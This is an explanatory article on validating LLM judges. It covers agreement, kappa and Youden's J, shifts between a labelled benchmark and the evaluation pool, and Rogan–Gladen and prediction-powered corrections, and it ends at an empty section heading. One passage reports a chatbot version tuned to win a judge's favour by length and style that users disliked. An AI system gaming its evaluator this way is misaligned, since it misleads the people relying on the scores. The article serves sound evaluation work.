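# Validating LLM Judges: Matching the Benchmark to the Evaluation Pool and Avoiding Overfitting

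## What does a validation benchmark for a judge measure?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares other systems' answers in place of a person. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. A team that changes its chatbot every week cannot pay people to grade thousands of answers each time, but it can pay once to have a few hundred graded. Those answers and their human labels form the validation benchmark, which some papers call a calibration set or a golden set. The evaluation pool is the far larger set of answers that the judge then scores, mostly without human labels.

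Suppose a team has 20,000 chatbot answers to score. People label 300 of them, or 300 similar answers from an earlier project, as good or bad. The judge agrees with their labels on 255 of the 300, or 85%. The team concludes that the judge is right about 85% of the time, runs it on all 20,000 answers and reports the share it rates as good.

In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, LLM judges scored about 20,500 answers and three people audited 1,000 of them. One judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human consensus on 90.8% of the 997 answers that had valid labels. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal-court judgments, used a much smaller check, in which four legal experts reviewed 50 random cases. The paper cites the result as support for "large-scale judicial analysis". In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025)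 describe the usual practice as labelling a small slice and hoping that the correlation holds, which they call ubiquitous and "statistically unsound".

The 85% agreement on the 300 items is a sound estimate of agreement on the 20,000 only if the 300 were drawn at random from the 20,000 and nobody used them to adjust the judge. The two agreement rates then differ only by sampling error, with a margin of about 4 percentage points either way for 300 labels and about 10 for 50. The estimate can be wrong if the 300 differ from the 20,000, for instance because they came from an older chatbot or from easier questions. It can also be wrong if someone tuned the judge on the 300, rewriting its prompt until the agreement looked good, because the 85% then partly reflects those particular items.

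### Verdicts and labels

The judge in this example works pass/fail: it reads one query and one answer and returns a verdict, sometimes by applying a cut-off to a score between 0 and 1. A pairwise judge reads a query with two answers and picks the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls pairwise judging the dominant format. A pairwise judge may, however, favour whichever answer comes first, or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict of the small model Qwen 3 8B on 19% of pairs from MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairwise comparisons. Careful evaluators therefore show the judge each pair in both orders.

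Both formats treat the human label as the truth. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements beforehand by a fixed rule. In practice, people disagree a fair amount. The three annotators in *SciIntBench* matched one another on 90.5% to 93.2% of answers, depending on the pair, so a judge that matched their consensus 90.8% of the time did so about as often as they matched each other. A validation benchmark measures how closely a judge matches a particular group of labellers, and 100% agreement is seldom realistic.

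### From a table of counts to agreement, kappa and Youden's J

Agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It leaves out a lot of information, as two versions of the 300 labels show. The counts below are three times those in two tables from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), a medical statistics paper.

| | Even set: people say good | Even set: people say bad | Lopsided set: people say good | Lopsided set: people say bad |
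|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 120 | 27 | 240 | 30 |
| Judge fails | 18 | 135 | 15 | 15 |

The two verdicts match on 120 + 135 = 255 answers in the even set and 240 + 15 = 255 in the lopsided set, so agreement is 85% in both. But in the lopsided set, the judge passes 30 of the 45 bad answers. A program that passed every answer would also score 85% there, because people called 255 of the 300 answers good.

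Sensitivity and specificity distinguish these cases. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. On the even set, sensitivity is 120/138 = 0.87 and specificity is 135/162 = 0.83. On the lopsided set, sensitivity rises to 240/255 = 0.94, but specificity falls to 15/45 = 0.33. This specificity estimate is based on only 45 answers, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.48.

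Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. It is calculated as kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and people each kept their own rate of "good" verdicts but assigned them independently. Observed agreement is 0.85 in both sets. In the even set, the judge passes 49% of answers and people pass 46%, so p_e = 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. In the lopsided set, p_e = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is only 0.07/0.22 = 0.32. Kappa can be low despite high agreement because, on a lopsided set, chance alone would produce most of the agreement.

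A low kappa does not prove that a judge is bad, though. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out a standard objection, that raters get no credit under kappa for correctly recognising that most cases belong to one class. If the judge from the even set keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but is tested on a set in which 95% of the answers are good, agreement rises slightly to 87% while kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.34. Norman and colleagues describe the limiting case. The standard loading code for RewardBench, a pairwise benchmark, always puts the right answer first, so every judge gets a kappa of zero. With the positions shuffled, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

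Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a given kappa. *AppellateGen* describes 0.452 as "substantial agreement", while Norman and colleagues call 0.48 moderate. Comparing kappa with percent agreement also requires care. On MT-Bench, the same 21 judges reached 79% to 85% agreement but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and kappa's correction for chance agreement explains only part of that gap. MT-Bench allows ties, so a guess would be right about one time in three, and 85% agreement would then correspond to a kappa near 0.78. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the agreement figures exclude every item that people called a tie.

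Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one; here it comes to 0.70 for the even set and 0.27 for the lopsided one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right single number for choosing a judge, and their reason is simple algebra. If a share x of a chatbot's answers is truly good, the judge will on average pass a share

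y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

When x changes by some amount, y changes by J times that amount. Two chatbots that truly differ by 10 points will seem to differ by 7 points under the first set of error rates and by fewer than 3 under the second. This shrinkage makes small differences hard to distinguish from noise.

Choosing by agreement can therefore pick the worse judge. Collot and colleagues give an example from safety testing, with 1,000 labelled answers of which 8.3% break the rules. One judge agrees with 90% of the labels but catches only 57% of the violations, and has a J of 0.49. Another agrees with 85% of the labels but catches 76% of the violations, and has a J of 0.61. In 75.2% of their 100,000 simulated choices, picking by J found the judge that ranked systems best, compared with 67.5% for picking by agreement. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn evenly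 from the whole range, which included useless judges, so the advantage among real candidates could be larger or smaller. J also weighs both kinds of mistake equally, which suits comparing chatbots better than filtering dangerous answers.

### Queries, answers and three kinds of shift

Collot and colleagues recommend J partly because it does not depend on the share of good answers in the benchmark. But sensitivity can still change if the kind of good answers changes, and specificity can change if the kind of bad answers does. For example, a judge that catches nonsense may well miss a fluent answer with one wrong figure.

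Singh and colleagues separate the query distribution, which covers the subjects and difficulty of the questions, from the answer distribution, which covers the style, ability and model-family quirks of the responses. A pairwise judge reads one draw from the query distribution and two from the answer distribution. The two distributions can change independently. New users or a new product bring new queries, whereas a new chatbot brings new answers to the old ones. If the team's 300 labels date from last year's chatbot, the queries may match the pool perfectly even though the answers don't match it at all.

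Statisticians had terms for such mismatches long before LLM judges existed. The team's task is called quantification, which means using an imperfect classifier to estimate what share of a large set belongs to a class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts the possible mismatches into three types.

Label shift means that the share of good answers differs between the benchmark and the pool, but the good answers are of the same kind in both, and so are the bad ones. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of influenza. When flu season starts, many more people have pneumonia, but pneumonia produces the same symptoms as before. Lee and colleagues explain that this shift is common in LLM judging because teams collect expensive labels in advance, partly to study the judge's mistakes, and the answers to be scored arrive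 later in batches of varying quality. A pure label shift leaves the judge's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but it changes the probability that a passed answer is good. In the even set, 120 of the 147 passed answers, or 82%, are good. If only a tenth of the pool were good, 37% of the same judge's passes would be correct.

Under covariate shift, the benchmark and the pool contain different mixes of queries or answers, but the human label for any given item stays the same. For the chatbot team, programming questions might make up 10% of the benchmark and 40% of the pool. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that a survey has this problem when it reaches some groups more easily than others. Each person's reply doesn't depend on who else takes part, but the sample contains the groups in the wrong proportions.

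Conditional shift means that the relation between the judge's score and the human label differs between the benchmark and the evaluation pool. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives another medical example, in which a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might later be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia. A program trained on the older labels would still call it bacterial pneumonia. With LLM judges, the labelling rules may change in the same way, but the judge's own biases can also change the relation. Landesberg and Narayan point to judges that reward long answers. With such a judge, a score of 0.8 for a wordy chatbot corresponds to a different human label than a score of 0.8 for a terse one.

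The three types of shift overlap. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label shift and covariate shift can hold together when the input fully determines the label, and a benchmark with one settled human label per item comes close to that. Any change in the mix of items then counts as covariate shift, and label shift is the special case in which only the proportions of good and bad items change. A covariate shift can also produce a conditional one. If the pool contains more long answers than the benchmark and the judge overrates length, an answer scored 0.8 is less likely to be good than it was on the benchmark, even though no human label has changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains that calibration, the property that answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time, depends on the distribution as well as the judge. The review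 *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers one medical judge that had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary items and 0.24 on altered ones.

### How developers make judges, and how tuning misleads

A general-purpose judge is a broadly trained model that a developer turns into a judge by prompting it with the criteria and the verdict format, without changing its weights. A fine-tuned judge is a model that a developer has trained further on examples of judgments. Singh and colleagues describe the common training methods, all of which start from items with a known correct verdict. In supervised fine-tuning, a teacher model writes judgments with their reasoning, and the developer trains the new judge to imitate those that reach the correct verdict. Direct preference optimization also uses the incorrect judgments, training the judge to prefer correct ones over them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need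 a teacher's explanations, because the developer can use the known verdict to reward or penalise what the judge writes.

Either kind of judge can overfit to its benchmark, which means it improves on the benchmark's particular items or format but not on new ones. This can happen without any change to the judge's weights. If a team tries twenty cut-offs for the judge's score and keeps the one that agrees best with the 300 labels, it has fitted the judge to those labels, and part of the judge's 85% agreement is luck. Collot and colleagues therefore ask for labelled data beyond the golden set for choosing the cut-off.

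Overfitting differs from the problem that arises when the system under test is optimised to score well with the judge. Landesberg and Narayan describe an example of the latter, in which a team ships the chatbot version its judge prefers and finds that users hate it, because the judge had been rewarding length and style. In overfitting, the judge has adapted to the labels, which can happen even when no one has optimised the answers for anything. Afrin and Shihab make the same distinction in their experiments by holding the judge and the answers fixed, so that any failure they find arises "without optimization pressure against the judge".

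## Which differences between benchmark and pool bias the result?

Most teams run a judge on the pool to estimate the share of answers that people would call good. They can report the judge's pass rate as it stands or use the benchmark to correct it for the judge's mistakes. Two corrections are common, and each assumes that a different property of the judge carries over from the benchmark to the pool, so a mismatch can bias one correction without biasing the other.

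### The pass rate and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the true share of good answers in the pool, q1 the judge's sensitivity, q0 its specificity, and p the share of answers that it passes. In these symbols, the previous section's formula for the pass rate adds the good answers that the judge recognises to the bad ones that it lets through:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Suppose that half of the team's 20,000 answers are good, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 9,000 of the 10,000 good answers and 3,000 of the 10,000 bad ones, so the pass rate p is 0.6, which is 10 points too high. Scoring more answers doesn't help, because the expected pass rate is 0.6 for a pool of any size. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when θ, the true share of good answers, equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.75 here. The pass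 rate overstates θ for chatbots below that value and understates it for chatbots above it.

The correction comes from solving the equation for θ. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = (1 − q0) + θ(q1 + q0 − 1), and therefore

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. In the example, the judge would pass 30% of the answers if all of them were bad and 90% if all were good. The observed 60% is halfway between, so half of the answers are good. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and it is now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

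*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

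The formula fails when J is 0, because the judge then passes good and bad answers equally often and its pass rate doesn't depend on the share of good answers. The formula can also return impossible values. If a judge with a specificity of 0.7 passed only 25% of the pool, the corrected share would be negative, because such a judge should pass about 30% even of a pool with no good answers. Sampling noise can cause this, but Edwards and colleagues point out that it may also mean the validation data don't suit the population under study. The code that Lee and colleagues publish replaces impossible values with 0 or 1, so a team that uses it should first check the unclipped value for signs of a mismatch.

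### The prediction-powered correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. They take the judge's average verdict on the pool and subtract its average error on the labelled items. For a pass/fail judge, this gives

estimate = pool pass rate − (benchmark pass rate − share of benchmark answers that people call good).

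Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator. It also works for scores on a scale, where sensitivity and specificity have no direct meaning. The basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are random samples from the same distribution, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some forms of shift.

A later refinement, PPI++, adds a weight that limits how much a poor judge can influence the result:

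estimate = share of good benchmark answers + weight × (pool pass rate − benchmark pass rate).

A weight of 1 gives the original method. PPI++ uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, which shrinks towards 0 as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form, with a weight of 1/J.

In the even benchmark of 300 labels from the previous section, people passed 46% of the answers, the judge passed 49%, and J was 0.70. If the judge then passes 60% of the pool, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 62% good answers, the original prediction-powered estimate is 57%, and the PPI++ estimate is about 54%. All three methods start at 46% and differ only in how much they add for the 11-point gap between the judge's two pass rates. Rogan–Gladen attributes the whole gap to better answers and divides it by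 0.70, because a judge with a J of 0.70 registers only 70% of any real improvement. The original prediction-powered method adds the gap unchanged, and PPI++ adds only part of it. If the answers in the pool are no better and the judge is simply more lenient towards them, the gap should get a weight of 0, which leaves the estimate at 46%.

A team can't tell from pass rates alone which of these is true, but it can compute the gap without new labels. If the gap is large, the choice of correction matters a great deal. Even a gap of zero doesn't rule out bias, because a fall in quality can offset a more lenient judge.

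### When only the share of good answers differs

Label shift is the case that favours Rogan–Gladen. The judge from the first example has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, so p = 0.6 in a pool where half of the answers are good. Rogan–Gladen returns (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.5 whatever share of the benchmark is good, because that share does not appear in the formula.

The prediction-powered estimate does depend on it. If 75% of the benchmark answers are good, the judge wrongly fails 7.5% of the benchmark and wrongly passes another 7.5%. Its average error there is zero, so the method subtracts nothing and returns 0.6, the same as the raw pass rate. If only 25% are good, the judge passes 45% of the benchmark, which is 20 points too many. The method subtracts those 20 points from the pool's 60% and returns 0.4. Under a pure label shift, the estimate is always a blend,

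J × (pool's true share) + (1 − J) × (benchmark's true share).

The better the judge, the further the estimate moves from the benchmark's value towards the correct one. PPI++ relies on the benchmark even more. In the 75% case, with a large pool and the weight computed from the benchmark, it would return about 0.66. Fiedler describes PPI++ as degrading gracefully when the judge is poor, since it falls back on the human labels. This helps only if the labelled answers are like those in the pool.

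Lee and colleagues state that Rogan–Gladen needs only the probability of each verdict given the true label to be the same in the benchmark and the pool. Under label shift, bias arises in methods that carry over the probability that an answer is good given the judge's verdict, and in the prediction-powered method, which carries over the average error. They simulated a judge with the error rates used here, 1,000 pool answers and 200 benchmark labels, and varied the share of good answers in the benchmark from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the pool. Over 10,000 repetitions, Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased and the four alternatives did not. The prediction-powered error, calculated with the blend formula, reaches 10 points at either end of that range, as large as the error of the uncorrected pass rate.

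Landesberg and Narayan checked this on human votes, using 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots. Their own method uses the benchmark to estimate which human label to expect at each judge score, so label shift should bias it. When they changed the benchmark's class balance from its natural rate of about 51% to 30% or 70%, their method was off by 14 points in one direction or the other, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The result is more credible because it counts against the method the paper proposes. But they created the shift by resampling, which ensures that the good answers in the benchmark are of the same kind as those in the pool, and likewise for the bad answers. The experiment confirms the algebra on real judge errors but can't show how often real benchmarks differ from their pools only in class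 balance.

### What the robustness costs in precision

Rogan–Gladen is robust but gives wider intervals, because its formula divides by J and so also divides every sampling error in p, q1 and q0 by J. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples, when benchmark and pool come from the same distribution, the prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with its best weight is even more precise, and for pass/fail verdicts no standard method is more precise than PPI++. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

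Another test compared the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair. It used a random tenth of the votes as the benchmark and repeated the split 1,000 times. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for telling which chatbot people prefer. Even the PPI++ result is modest, since the roughly 45 human votes in each benchmark would give an interval about 25 points wide without a judge.

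Chen and colleagues drew each benchmark at random from the same votes as the pool, so their experiments contain no shift between the two. They leave label shift and covariate shift to future work. Because they compare the methods' precision when the benchmark matches the pool, their ranking is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, who compare bias when the two differ.

Rogan–Gladen is robust to label shift, but its estimates vary more, so it is more accurate than the alternatives only when the shift is large enough. In the simulated setting of Lee and colleagues, with 200 labels, the standard error is about 5 points for Rogan–Gladen and 3.5 for the original prediction-powered method. Even with the bias from the blend formula included, the prediction-powered estimate has the smaller typical error as long as the benchmark's share of good answers is within about 10 points of the pool's.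 The margin can be much narrower. In Landesberg and Narayan's Chatbot Arena test, the typical error without any shift was 0.9 points for their score-based method and 3.2 points for Rogan–Gladen. The bias of the score-based method grew in proportion to the shift, so a mismatch of roughly 4 points would have eliminated its advantage. A team that labelled last year's chatbot and now wants to score a better one can easily have a mismatch of more than 10 points.

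### When the mix of queries differs

The Rogan–Gladen correction no longer prevents bias when the judge's error rates differ between the benchmark and the pool, and a different mix of queries is enough to make them differ. Suppose that in both the benchmark and the pool, half of the answers to easy queries and half of the answers to hard queries are good. The judge evaluates answers to easy queries accurately but often misses mistakes in answers to hard ones.

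| Queries | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of benchmark | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 80% | 30% |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% | 70% |

On the benchmark, sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92 and specificity is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the judge agrees with people on 87% of the items. On the pool, with the same judge, raters and share of good answers, sensitivity falls to 0.845, specificity to 0.62, and agreement to about 73%.

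The judge passes 0.5 × 0.845 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 61% of the pool, against a true share of 50%. Rogan–Gladen, with the benchmark's error rates, gives (0.6125 + 0.82 − 1)/0.74 = 0.58. The prediction-powered method subtracts the judge's average error on the benchmark, 5 points, and gives 0.56. Both corrections reduce the error, but most of it remains. The judge passes 6.25 points more of the pool than of the benchmark, purely because it is more lenient on hard queries. The prediction-powered estimate is wrong by those 6.25 points. Rogan–Gladen does worse this time because it divides them by J, which makes its error 8.4 points. With a J of 0.3 on the benchmark, the same leniency would have made its error more than 20 points.

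The order can reverse again, in favor of Rogan–Gladen, if hard queries also produce more bad answers, as they usually would. With the same judge and the same two mixes of queries, if 80% of the answers to easy queries and 40% of those to hard ones are good, the true share of good answers is 52% in the pool and 72% in the benchmark. The judge passes 67% of the pool. Rogan–Gladen estimates 60% and the prediction-powered method 64%. The change in the share of good answers biases only the prediction-powered method, while the change in error rates biases both, so the better choice depends on which change is larger, and a team without labels from the pool doesn't know that.

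More labels from the same benchmark don't solve the problem either. In the first version of the example, a benchmark of 30,000 labels with the same mix would still lead to 0.58, with a very narrow interval around it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audits an automatic scorer on 288 items to correct its results on 300 others, and it makes the same point about its own data. A larger audit would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that error rates carry over from the audited items to the target.

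If the team knows which queries are hard, it can fix this mismatch. Lee and colleagues propose estimating sensitivity and specificity separately in each group, correcting each group's pass rate, and averaging the results, weighted by each group's share of the pool. This returns the true share in both versions of the example. The method needs enough labels in every group, but a benchmark of 300 with the mix above has only 60 hard queries, and the judge's J on them is 0.3. Like reweighting, it also works only for differences that someone has thought of and recorded.

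When the mix of items differs, the team must also say which set's average it is estimating. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with online comments, only some of which are labelled. The share of problematic comments can differ between the labelled set, the unlabelled set and the two combined. The chatbot team faces the same choice if it adds its 300 old answers to the 20,000 new ones. So few answers would hardly change the average, but a benchmark that made up a tenth of the total would matter.

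### Different raters or a changed rubric

So far we have assumed that all raters apply the same standard. If the benchmark's raters are stricter than the people whose opinion the team cares about, or if the team has rewritten its rubric since the items were labeled, the labels reflect the wrong standard. Drawing the benchmark at random from the pool does not prevent this.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 answers, of which 500 are clearly good, 300 are clearly bad, and 200 are borderline, perhaps because they are correct but cite no source. The judge passes 95% of the clearly good answers, 60% of the borderline ones and 10% of the bad ones, for a raw pass rate of 62.5%. The old rubric counted borderline answers as good, so people would have passed 70%. Under the old labels, the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.90, and both corrections return exactly 70%. Then the team adds a rule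 that every answer must cite a source, which lowers the true share of good answers to 50%. Measured against the new rule, the same verdicts have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. If the team keeps using the old labels, both corrections still return 70%, which is further from the true share than the raw pass rate, because those labels reflect a standard the team has dropped.

Lee and colleagues' method assumes one settled label per item, but they acknowledge that where annotators disagree systematically, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments. Even small differences between raters can matter when systems are close. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the reference labels come from LLM raters, and two of them disagreed on 57 of 1,200 items, or 4.75%. The paper also considers label errors that move each system's share by up to 5 points, which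 could shift the difference between two systems by up to 10. Of three differences of about 2, 7 and 17 points, only the largest would be sure to keep its sign.

A judge's severity, meaning how much lower it marks than people do, can change when the whole setting changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 11 LLM judges with human graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and from ASAP, a collection of student essays in English. Between the two collections, the judges' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged five of the 11 judges for behaving differently. The paper calls these sizes exploratory because the collections differ in more than their rubrics, but they are large enough to support its advice against carrying a severity adjustment from one rubric or language to another. It also advises putting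 scores from different versions of a judge on a common scale before combining them. An automatic model update can make a benchmark out of date even when its queries, answers and human labels stay the same.

### What has to match depends on the use

Agreement transfers least reliably from benchmark to pool, though teams report it most often. It equals θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0, so it depends on the share of good answers, θ, as well as on both error rates. The judge in the label-shift example agrees with people on 85% of items when three quarters of the answers are good, 80% when half are, and 75% when a quarter are. Agreement would stay the same across these shares only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal.

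Ranking chatbots can be easier than estimating how good each one is. If the judge has the same error rates on all of them and J is above zero, the raw pass rates put them in the right order, apart from sampling noise. A shared correction, by either method, doesn't change that order, because it stretches or shifts all the pass rates in the same way. The benchmark's share of good answers then doesn't affect the ranking. But Fiedler shows that when the error rates differ between chatbots, a judge can confidently rank the worse of two models first, with a shared Rogan–Gladen correction making the mistake larger.

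Correcting each chatbot with its own labels removes that risk but adds noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots from Chatbot Arena this way, using 10% of the human votes as the benchmark. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never gave the exact human ranking in 100 random splits, while the corrected ones did in 37. With GPT-4.1, correction reduced the number of exact rankings from 86 to 46. When they used 40% of the votes as the benchmark, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the number from 61 to 75.

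A ranking can also be correct when an error makes the scores useless. Landesberg and Narayan included a chatbot set-up that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and used GPT-5's scores in place of human labels. Their calibrated judge overrated this set-up by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale but still ranked it last, because its true score was so far below the others.

When the goal is to choose a judge, the benchmark has to rank the candidates in the same order as the pool would. For example, a second judge might have a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85 on every query, easy or hard. The judge from the query example scores slightly higher on the benchmark, with a J of 0.74 against 0.73. On the pool, its J is 0.47, while the second judge's is still 0.73.

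Acting on a score threshold requires the closest match between benchmark and pool. Suppose the team sends out, without a human check, every answer that the judge passes. The team needs to know what share of those answers are good, and label shift alone changes that share. For the judge in the label-shift example, it falls from 90% on a benchmark where three quarters of the answers are good to 75% on the pool. A severity offset adds to the problem because even a constant offset, which leaves the order of the essays unchanged, can move many of them across a pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* tells practitioners to expect a judge's marks to differ from human ones by 23 to 189 points on a 1,000-point scale, depending on the judge.

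| Use | What must match between benchmark and pool | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting agreement | The share of good answers, sensitivity and specificity, raters and rubric | The mix of items, if none of these changes with it |
| Estimating a pass rate with Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity, raters and rubric | The share of good answers |
| Estimating a pass rate with the prediction-powered method | The judge's average error, raters and rubric | The mix of items, if the average error stays the same |
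| Ranking systems with raw scores or a shared correction | Raters and rubric; within the pool, error rates must be the same for every system | The share of good answers, and the level of the error rates while J stays above 0 |
| Choosing a judge | The order of the candidates by J, raters and rubric | The share of good answers, and the level of J |
| Acting on a score threshold | The share of good answers among those above the threshold, the score scale, raters and rubric | Items far below the threshold, if they stay there |

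## How much does a judge's accuracy change with the queries and the answers?

The hard-query example in the previous section assumed that a judge's J falls from 0.74 to 0.47 when the mix of queries changes. Experiments have found changes of that size in real judges, but lower agreement doesn't always mean the judge is less accurate. The new items may be harder to judge, or their labellers may have been less careful or followed a different standard. The cause matters because a better judge would help with hard items but can't fix unreliable labels.

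### Changing the queries

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 general-purpose judges on three pairwise benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the answer they preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items on mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, labelled by which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

In rankings by kappa, 11 of the 21 judges moved four or more places between benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench.

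Ranks exaggerate the instability. On MT-Bench, the judges in 5th and 17th place are only 3.5 points of kappa apart, and each kappa has a sampling margin of about 3 points either way, so much of the order in the middle of the table is noise. Agreement rates are more informative, and for some judges they changed a lot.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench |
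|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83% | 85% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% | 8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 68% | 13% | 38% |

A team that had validated Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench would have expected it to be right about 84% of the time. On JudgeBench, where guessing gives about 50%, it was right 66% of the time. Part of this drop must come from the judge, because its verdicts changed three times as often when the two answers were swapped, and measuring that doesn't require human labels.

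The two strongest judges, by contrast, agreed with the labels more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and their verdicts were slightly more stable. The labels probably limit their agreement on MT-Bench, since people with different tastes prefer different answers and no judge can match them all. Norman and colleagues also point out that the benchmarks measure different things. A judge can be good at predicting which answer people like and still miss an error in a proof.

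As a result, MT-Bench scores barely change when judges improve. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Several models had their built-in reasoning switched off or limited to make the judges comparable, so some of them might do better on JudgeBench in normal use.

Measuring how well people agree with each other on the same items can help separate poor labels from a poor judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) does this for two of its four datasets. On PandaLM, a set of pairwise comparisons, the best judge agreed with the human annotators at a kappa of 0.75, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.92, so the labels are reliable enough to show that the judge has room to improve. On a set of 200 technical answers, the best judge reached 0.62 and people reached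 0.56. A low score on this set is weak evidence of a poor judge, because a careful person would have scored no better.

The same study shows that the choice of queries also affects how much a bigger judge improves accuracy. Increasing the Qwen3 judge from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. On PandaLM it made almost no difference (78% and 77%). No judge was the best on all four datasets.

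### Which queries are hard for a judge?

Answers to hard questions aren't necessarily hard to judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, largely because they were given the verified answers to compare against. The figure is also partly circular, because people decided the correct label for only 47 of the 600 items. For the other 553, the label was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups had given, so average accuracy on those items could not fall below 90%.

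A team also can't find the items that are hard for the judge just by asking its labellers which ones they struggled with. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of summaries, adjusting for each summary's quality and each rater's severity. The remaining difficulty for people was only weakly correlated with the remaining difficulty for LLMs. The LLMs had relatively more trouble judging consistency, and people had more trouble judging coherence. A benchmark with many items that people found difficult may therefore contain few on which the judge fails.

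### Judging agents on different tasks

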